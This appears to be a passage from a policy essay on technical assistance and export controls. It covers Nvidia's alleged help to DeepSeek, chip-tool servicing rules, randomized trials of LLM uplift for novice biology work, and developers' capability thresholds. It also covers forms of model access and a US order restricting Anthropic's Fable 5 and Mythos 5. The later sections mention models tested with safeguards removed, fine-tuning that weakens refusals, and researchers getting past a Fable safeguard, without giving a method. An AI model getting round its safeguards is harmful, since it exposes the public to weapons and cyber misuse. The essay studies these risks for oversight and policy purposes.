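Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". SpaceDaily's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026), an AFP story, also reports Nvidia's claim that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors. In these statements, Nvidia does not say whether its engineers helped DeepSeek or how much difference they made.

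Moolenaar's main evidence is two short quotations. One credits the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", a phrase that Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributes to Nvidia. The other is a boast that DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for its full training. One GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

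Both phrases appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where DeepSeek uses them to describe its own work ("our optimized co-design"). An Nvidia employee may have copied the sentences into an internal summary. Moolenaar did not attach the records, so outsiders can't check the context of the quotations. The records may contain better evidence, but these two phrases don't show that Nvidia contributed anything.

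He also wrote that Nvidia's support dramatically improved R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But the figure he cited is for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

### What "co-design" means

DeepSeek uses the phrase to mean that one team designs the model, the training software and the use of the chips to suit one another, although the phrase suggests two companies designing something together. DeepSeek did not design the H800, so it had to fit everything else around the chip's weaknesses. Its technical report describes four main steps.

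1. DeepSeek chose a model that does less work. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that uses all its parameters every time, needs 2,448 billion.

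2. It limited the traffic this model creates. The experts are spread over many machines, so the chips constantly have to send each other data. Links inside a machine of eight chips were about three times as fast as links between machines. DeepSeek therefore let each token go to at most four machines, where the faster links passed it on to the right chip.

3. It hid the remaining delay. Communication would otherwise have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote scheduling software, DualPipe, that lets chips calculate on one batch of data while they send another. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and wrote some of their instructions in a low-level Nvidia language.

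4. It used shorter numbers. Eight-bit arithmetic can in theory run twice as fast as the usual sixteen-bit kind, but the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the results. In one test this produced errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 elements, and in trials the final training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the sixteen-bit result.

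An Nvidia engineer could have helped most with the last two steps, which depend on how the chip behaves in practice. For example, someone who knew about the 14-bit limit could have saved DeepSeek weeks of searching for the source of its errors. DeepSeek says it observed the limit itself and that its own engineers built the training software from the ground up. Its list of contributors includes no outside firm.

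That is some evidence against a large Nvidia contribution, but companies rarely thank a supplier's support staff in a technical report, and DeepSeek had reason to present the work as its own. The report cites Nvidia's public software and documentation, which DeepSeek could have used without contacting Nvidia. DeepSeek also gave advice to chip makers, ending its account of the training system with several pages of suggestions, including that chips add numbers more precisely. Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as saying that the relationship was partly meant to improve Nvidia's products.

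### How much could the help have added?

DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours for the finished training run consists of 2.664 million for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final adjustments. Measuring Nvidia's contribution would require knowing how many hours the same run would have taken without Nvidia's engineers, and nobody has published that number.

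Most of DeepSeek's saving relative to Meta came from its choice of model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times DeepSeek's figure for V3. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but V3 needs about a tenth of the computation per token. That explains nearly all of the difference, leaving only about 10 per cent for all other factors.

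The engineering still mattered, because a mixture of experts would have run badly without it. DeepSeek's main training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. It would have taken roughly twice as long if DeepSeek had not overlapped communication with computation. Without eight-bit arithmetic as well, the time might have doubled again, to about seven months. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for renting a chip, the total extra time would have cost about $16 million.

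This estimate is generous because it attributes two whole techniques to Nvidia, whose engineers may have contributed only a few suggestions. It also assumes that DeepSeek would have found no substitute, although other researchers had already published ways to reduce idle time and to train with shorter numbers. But the estimate covers only the final run. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and experiments from the 2.788 million hours, and an experienced adviser usually saves the most time at that stage by telling a team which approaches won't work.

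Chips are probably DeepSeek's bottleneck. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that money was never the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Moolenaar took a similar view in a December 2025 letter, writing that total computing power, not "theoretical per-chip efficiency", would keep driving progress (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His two letters seem to conflict, since the second credits efficiency with letting DeepSeek catch up, but they are compatible if efficiency counts as a substitute for chips. For a company with 2,000 chips, help that makes each one 10 per cent more productive is worth about as much as 200 more chips, and such help is worth most to a company that can't buy more.

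The House Select Committee on the CCP alleges in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* that DeepSeek trained on material it had unlawfully obtained from American models. If so, some of V3's quality came from that material rather than from how efficiently the chips ran.

The committee could settle much of this by publishing dated exchanges between the engineers. If the records showed DeepSeek's training speed before and after a piece of advice, an assessor could estimate the uplift directly.

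### What the military gained

Moolenaar relies mainly on an October 2025 report from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, which cites Chinese procurement records. He writes that military hospitals and mobilisation planners have reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, and that the armed forces are testing related tools for command and intelligence work. The hospital and planning uses are fairly mundane, while command and intelligence uses would matter more. But a tender or a test shows what a military wants to do, and it may be years before the tool changes how anyone fights.

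DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military unit can download one without asking DeepSeek or Nvidia. Military use is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek has a partnership with the military. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese military could still use other companies' free models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series. To estimate the military's gain from Nvidia's help, an assessor would have to measure how much better DeepSeek's model is than the best alternative at a given task, then estimate how much of that difference came from Nvidia's help. Moolenaar's letter contains neither estimate.

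Efficient design may still have helped the military by making the model cheap to run as well as to train. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000. A hospital or planning office could afford such a server and keep its data on its own premises. But the saving comes mostly from the mixture of experts, the part of the design where Nvidia's engineers could help least.

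### What Nvidia could have known

Moolenaar concedes that in 2024 DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. He writes that Nvidia treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". The committee published its own report on DeepSeek in April 2025, after Nvidia had given the help the committee now criticises. An assessor working in 2024 would probably have approved the support, much as a university would have approved Rihab Taha's work on tobacco plants.

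It is fair to ask how thoroughly Nvidia checks its Chinese partners. In 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 such partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, because of their military ties. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products or that the suppliers delivered them. Nvidia answered that any company can join its partner network and that joining doesn't mean receiving products. Still, journalists found these links in procurement data, so Nvidia's compliance staff could have found them too.

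Such a search would probably not have flagged DeepSeek in 2024, because few people outside the industry had heard of it. Asking how DeepSeek distributed its models would have been more useful, since it was already releasing them openly. A military is almost certain to get an open-weight developer's models, however honest the developer is. The assessor can therefore spend less time on the customer's loyalties and more on whether the help would make the model much better than those already freely available.

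### The H200 rule

Two weeks before Moolenaar wrote his letter, the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department reviews such sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the bureau's press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

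The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will refuse a license for the same chips if a seller ships them from another country or moves them within China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must also certify that American customers have enough supply, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that the seller has checks on customers and remote access. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers too.

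The exporter must certify that the chips will not serve military end users. Moolenaar says the rule forbids buyers from transferring the chips to military or security services or letting those services use them remotely. He thinks violations are inevitable, because China's policy of military-civil fusion leaves no reliable line between civilian and military companies.

The DeepSeek case raises a narrower problem. By his account, a buyer could keep every promise about the chips and still publish a model trained on them, which the military could then download without touching an H200. Better checks on the chips' location would not prevent this. The government would have to set conditions on what buyers do with the models they train, which would be a much larger step.

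The rule does not appear to cover technical support. Its title refers to commodities, which American export law distinguishes from software and technology, and the rule changes how officials review licences to sell them. An engineer who helps a Chinese customer tune a training run would therefore need to check other rules.

| Rule | What it controls | Does it reach technical support? |
|---|---|---|
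| H200 rule, January 2026 | Licences for exporting certain chips to China | Apparently not |
| Technology controls | Listed information about developing or producing chips | Yes, if the engineer reveals listed information |
| US-persons rule on weapons and military intelligence | Any service by an American that knowingly assists those uses | Yes, but only with knowledge or official notice |
| US-persons rule on chip factories | Help with making advanced chips in China | Yes, including servicing tools |

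In May 2025 the Commerce Department said the third of these can apply to Americans who support the training of AI models for a Chinese party, if they know the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary military uses, such as a military hospital's records system, would not meet that test. Nvidia's support in 2024 would not meet it either if, as Moolenaar accepts, nobody outside DeepSeek had reason to suspect a military purpose.

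Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a small number of H200 sales had gone through, while the Chinese government was blocking its companies from importing the chip, according to The Wire China.

### Servicing the tools that make chips

Chip factories depend on their suppliers' engineers far more than AI developers do. Their most demanding machines are lithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. These tools drift out of alignment, their parts wear out, and a small error can ruin a whole batch. Suppliers therefore keep engineers at or near large factories to recalibrate the machines and help raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

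In October 2022 the United States restricted this support directly. Under the new rule, Americans needed a licence to ship, arrange shipments of or service tools and parts for making advanced chips at factories in China, even when the tools and parts came from another country. The rule covered factories making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set densities.

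American toolmakers responded immediately by pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, though those companies still had to follow the other controls on their products. An American engineer at ASML could go back to work, but one hired directly by a Chinese factory still needed a licence. The exemption makes sense because a Dutch colleague could have done the same repair, so the engineer's nationality had little effect on how much the factory learned.

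It also shows the rule's main weakness, its dependence on allied governments. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act to press those governments to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools, including limits on servicing machines already in China. If the governments refused, the United States would extend its own controls to foreign-made tools.

### The Shenzhen prototype

ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. Recruits received large signing bonuses, and some worked under false names. The project bought parts from older ASML machines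 on the second-hand market, and about 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together.

According to Reuters, the machine generates extreme-ultraviolet light but has not produced a working chip. It fills almost an entire factory floor and is much cruder than ASML's. The team has had particular trouble with the precision optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These details all come from anonymous sources, and no outside engineer has examined the machine.

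ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its customers didn't sell chips made with the technology until 2019. If China managed the same step in five years, the former employees might account for much of the time saved, because they knew which approaches had failed. Some of it would also come from copying a machine that already works, which would make the Chinese team faster than ASML even without their help. An assessor using Stewart's scale might put the light source at level 4 or 5 and the complete machine lower, since the team still has to make the light source, the optics and the moving stages work together for months at a time.

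Neither the ban on selling EUV machines nor the rules on servicing would have stopped these engineers. They had learned the work legally in ASML's laboratories, and the US-persons rule doesn't apply to a Chinese or Dutch citizen who has never lived in America. Australia's permit system for former military staff is closer to what would be needed, but a similar system for every retired lithography engineer would restrict thousands of people who have no wish to work in Shenzhen.

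### Should suppliers cut off support?

The case for withdrawing support is strongest for machines that need it continually, because the supplier keeps leverage after the sale, much like a country that sells fuel for a power station. Cutting off service could reduce the output of machines that China already owns, which a ban on new sales can't do. It would also end the informal teaching that happens when visiting engineers solve problems in front of the factory's staff.

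Opponents answer that the threat to end service works only until the supplier carries it out. A factory that loses its service contract has to train its own technicians, buy spare parts elsewhere and give Chinese toolmakers a chance they might not otherwise have had. New toolmakers need working factories to try their machines and report faults, but for years Chinese factories preferred proven foreign machines. The supplier also can no longer see what the factory is making.

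The revenue of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, which is some evidence that withdrawing support speeds up China's replacement of foreign tools. But China had been subsidising a domestic industry for years before the 2022 controls, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. If China intends to replace foreign tools whatever the suppliers do, withdrawing support speeds that up by less than Naura's growth suggests. Also, the recruitment of foreign chip specialists that Reuters described began in 2019, three years before the limits on servicing.

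Continued support doesn't reliably keep a customer dependent. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how engineers prepared to run DeepSeek's models on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. They used the methods DeepSeek had worked out on Nvidia's H800 as a reference. If Nvidia helped with those methods, some of its help made a competitor's product more useful. That would weaken Nvidia's suggestion that restrictions mainly benefit foreign competitors, at least for support that teaches general methods.

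The two sides mostly disagree about timing. Someone who thinks the next two or three years of AI development will matter most should be willing to accept a more self-sufficient China later in order to slow it now. Someone who expects a long competition should worry more about creating a permanent rival. Both views allow different kinds of support to be treated differently. Replacing a worn part keeps a machine at the performance the customer paid for, whereas helping a factory make finer circuits with an old machine gives it a capability that no licence for the machine covered. Similarly, Nvidia can fix a software fault for every customer at once without giving DeepSeek an advantage over the others. But sending engineers to tune one company's training run deserves a separate decision, with a record of what they taught and what changed afterwards.

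## Measuring what people learn from AI models

What people learn from an AI model is easier to measure than the effect of most technical assistance, because researchers can give the same model to a hundred people, withhold it from a hundred others and compare the two groups. Most technical assistance can't be tested this way. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, suppliers don't assign reactors at random, and instructors all teach differently. Nobody has published a comparison of DeepSeek's work before and after any help from Nvidia.

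Like a teacher, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can explain a method at the learner's level, answer follow-up questions, and suggest why an attempt failed from a description or photograph. Unlike a hired trainer, who eventually leaves, it stays available for as long as the learner has access to it. But it can't demonstrate a movement by hand, and it may miss a mistake that the learner doesn't think to mention.

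### What a good trial needs

Researchers should randomly assign participants to a group that uses the AI or a control group that doesn't. If participants could choose, the keener or more skilled ones might choose the AI, and their success would make it look more helpful than it was. The control group should have internet access, because a real learner would have it too.

The tasks should include the steps where a real learner would probably fail, though researchers can replace anything dangerous with a harmless equivalent. Participants also need enough time to fail and try again.

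Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results. If a trial has twenty independent measures and the AI makes no difference to any of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Graders shouldn't know which participants had access to the AI. To measure what a determined user could learn, researchers should also test the model without its safeguards, because such a user may get around them.

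### A trial with 153 novices

One trial met most of these conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had tried to predict this trial's results. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

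The researchers set five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a common laboratory tool that is not known to cause disease.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. It came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, and finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

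After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave about an 86 per cent chance that AI helped at all.

For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task in a longer project. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, that interval runs from a loss of 2 percentage points, which would mean that the AI hindered novices, to a gain of 9, which would more than double the number who succeed.

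The trial therefore neither shows useful uplift nor rules it out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The later estimate makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than a preset outcome because the researchers chose that analysis after the main result had proved uninformative.

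### What the participants found difficult

The models were least helpful where the novices had to choose the right materials for assembling DNA. Novices with AI made their first requests sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of novices without it, because the models frequently gave wrong answers. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer that would be obvious to a trained biologist, so the result is a poor guide to how much the same models could help an expert.

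Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because much of a manual skill is tacit, and so easier to learn by watching someone work than by reading. But more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, which complicates this explanation. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

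Participants also misjudged how useful the models were. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Assessors should therefore be cautious about surveys that ask users how much they learned from a model.

The participants may not have used the models as well as they could. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to improve results.

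The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But participants couldn't ask another person for help and had at most 156 hours, whereas someone with a serious purpose might spend a year. The trial also used older models than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed in 2026.

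The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have made the change to favour either group.

### Written and computer-based tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and 17 per cent with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was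 a little over three times as high with AI.

On one set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices averaged 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI averaged 22 per cent. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

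The two studies probably reached different results mainly because they measured different things. A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they still have to do what the answer describes. On the written test, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. People in both studies could also use the AI during the tasks that were scored, so neither study shows how much they would have remembered without it. How much they remember makes no difference if they can keep using the model, but it matters if the developer later blocks their account.

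In a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the main scientific paper on the method, and those with AI did no better than the others (53 per cent against 58). This suggests that much of the AI's help elsewhere may have been in finding the right paper. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

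The design was also looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and the researchers relied partly on trust to keep the control group from using AI. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they make the size of the effect less certain.

Expert troubleshooting tests assess a model's advice without involving a novice. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading model gave better practical advice than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Such a test can show that expert advice is available, but the person in the laboratory still has to ask the right question, tell the model accurately what went wrong and carry out the advice.

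| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Whether novices complete practical work | Obtaining materials and equipment; joining the tasks together |
| Computer study by Zhang and colleagues | Whether novices reach correct answers or write working code | Manual skill |
| Written planning trials | Whether a plan contains the necessary information | Whether anyone could carry it out |
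| Virology Capabilities Test | Whether a model's advice matches or beats an expert's | Whether a novice could obtain and use the advice |

Developers have based decisions on small planning trials. Anthropic's 2025 trials with Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections. Such trials have sometimes had only eight to ten participants, so one unusually capable person could noticeably change the result.

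### How developers turn results into thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will take extra precautions. The three companies whose models were in the laboratory trial all have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but the companies assume different users and baselines.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division between High and Critical capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides by severity of harm instead. It has a critical capability level for severe harm and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm. Its thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

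| Threshold | Assumed user | What the model would make possible | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, then using, a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Developing a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
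| OpenAI High | A novice with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completing the whole process alone | None stated separately |
| Google DeepMind critical level | Someone with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

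The laboratory trial's participants most resemble the users in CB-1 and OpenAI's High level. Their results provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns a well-funded team that already has trained scientists. Testing that threshold directly would be difficult, because Anthropic thinks the specialists whom the model would replace number only in the hundreds worldwide.

None of these definitions gives a number for how much help is enough, so a developer has to decide whether a result of 1.4 times means that a model can "significantly help" or gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance a score on each one that will serve as a warning sign. If the results leave doubt, an internal advisory group can ask for deeper work, including laboratory studies, before it makes a recommendation. Google DeepMind similarly sets "alert thresholds"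 meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which test results would settle the matter, so it relies on written arguments about the risk.

Developers have to use judgement when the evidence is this mixed, but that leaves outsiders with little to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If developers registered the main outcome before a trial, as the laboratory researchers did, outsiders could at least see what they had thought important before the results were known.

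Developers can also change the wording of a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that in 2026 Anthropic replaced a description about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with the current one, about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet, since a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

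Developers have treated some thresholds as crossed without a decisive trial. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's policy, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. The time saved is good evidence that the advice was sound, but only indirect evidence of whether it would help people with a basic science degree, who may not be able to use it.

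OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its approach on its 2025 framework. Applying that framework, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a new model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. In cybersecurity, the model can often carry out the attack itself, so a test doesn't need a novice to follow the model's instructions. In biology, someone or something still has to do the physical work, so a high score on a written test is less conclusive.

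### The dispute over the baseline

The baselines in the table are all fixed. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. These comparisons show how much AI has added in total. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 leaves out whatever earlier models contributed, but that was probably little for a team trying to develop a new weapon.

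The argument for a baseline later than 2021 is that people now have other models to use. If anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight model, one more release gives a dangerous user almost nothing. The existing model will also remain available, because nobody can recall released weights. The later baseline is therefore the right counterfactual for a single company deciding on a single model. A training supplier makes the same argument when another trainer would teach the course if it declined.

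If companies measure uplift against what people can already do with other companies' models, two companies with equally good models can each count their own uplift as zero, even if both models help people. A company that uses its own previous model as the baseline leaves out even more, because it also excludes help that it provided itself.

Total uplift can grow with each new model. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed at a task with only the internet, that each new model makes them 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, and that the developer considers a doubling significant.

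| Novices use | Chance of success | Compared with the previous row | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 5.0% | | |
| First model | 6.5% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Second model | 8.5% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Third model | 11.0% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Fourth model | 14.3% | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

No model exceeds the threshold when each is compared only with its predecessor, even though novices end up nearly three times as likely to succeed. The third model does exceed it when the comparison is with the internet.

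Small differences between successive models are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the third and fourth models at the usual significance level, but only about 155 in each to compare the fourth model with the internet. A developer that compared each new model with its previous one in a trial of ordinary size would therefore probably find no significant difference, and could honestly report this after every release.

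A fixed baseline avoids this problem but has others. Researchers can block chatbots during a trial, but they can't remove AI-written pages from the internet or find many students in 2026 who have never learned from a chatbot. And once one model has crossed a fixed threshold, more capable successors normally will too, so the threshold no longer helps distinguish a small increase in danger from a large one.

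All three companies define their thresholds with fixed baselines, but they allow comparisons with other developers' models when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind says its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, though it lists this as one factor among several.

OpenAI attaches more conditions. It may reduce its safeguards after another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own share of that risk is small. If the comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, its board and a separate trust must approve the report.

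OpenAI's last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not stop it, because a developer can weaken its safeguards considerably and still have stronger ones than another developer whose safeguards are very weak. Anthropic's rule has the advantage of keeping the total visible, although the company still writes the estimate itself.

An assessor can avoid much of the dispute by reporting two figures. Suppose the best open-weight model in the invented example would give novices an 11 per cent chance of success. The fourth model then adds 3.3 percentage points to what people can already get, and AI as a whole has added 9.3 points. The 3.3-point figure is relevant to what one company can prevent by holding back its model, and the 9.3-point figure to what developers and governments could prevent together if the open-weight model were not already public.

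The developer should have to name the alternative and test it on the same tasks, just as a supplier should have to name the other trainer. An open-weight model may match a new one on a written test but be worse at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. A novice may also have to acquire equipment and skill before they can run the open-weight model.

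## Deciding who may use an AI model

A developer can give one customer a chatbot that refuses questions about hacking, another a version of the same model that answers them, and a third a copy of the model to keep. The developer can use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra precautions, but what a particular user gains also depends on the form of access.

### Five forms of access

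Most people have filtered use of a model. They type a question into an app, or their own software sends it to the developer's servers through an API (a connection between programs), and the model answers unless a safeguard blocks the request. Users can learn from the answers if they ask why a method works. This is much like the machine-tool maker's telephone line when the staff may discuss only repairs.

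Vetted users may get the same model with reduced safeguards. A bank's security team, for example, could ask it to look for weaknesses in the bank's own systems. The team can use abilities that the safeguards keep from the public, although the model itself is no more capable.

In fine-tuning, the customer supplies its own examples and the developer's system adjusts a private copy of the model to fit them, giving the customer a tool for its task. Fine-tuning can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes by accident, so the developer should test the adjusted copy again.

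The developer's engineers can teach a customer which jobs to give the model, how to catch its mistakes and how to connect it to other software. The customer's staff keep these skills and can apply them to a rival developer's model.

Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, remove its safeguards and train it further. They still need suitable chips and people who can run it.

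| Form of access | Supplies answers? | Teaches? | Lets the user build further? | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered use | Yes, except blocked ones | Yes, if the user asks for explanations | A little, by collecting the answers | The account |
| Reduced safeguards | Yes, including sensitive ones | Yes, on more subjects | A little more, with the same method | The account |
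| Fine-tuning | Yes, suited to one task | Not much more | Yes, on the developer's servers | The adjusted copy |
| Help from engineers | Better ones, from better use | Yes, more than any other form | Yes, through what staff learn | Future help only |
| Weights | Yes, with or without filters | Yes, and specialists can study the model itself | Yes, without permission | Nothing |

The table is ordered roughly from the smallest gain to the largest, but the order can change with the user. A skilled hacker might gain more from a week's access to an unfiltered leading model than from the weights of a mediocre one.

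### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable, an older and weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme.

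Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either version to any foreign person. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

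The letter has two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq. One is a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a requirement on one company without a published regulation.

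Officials feared that military intelligence services in those countries could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in the same newspaper, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reporters from both agencies had seen the letter. The two accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the risk but offered no evidence that any such service had used the models or tried to.

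The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Until then, the government seems to have been satisfied with the safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and approved its release.

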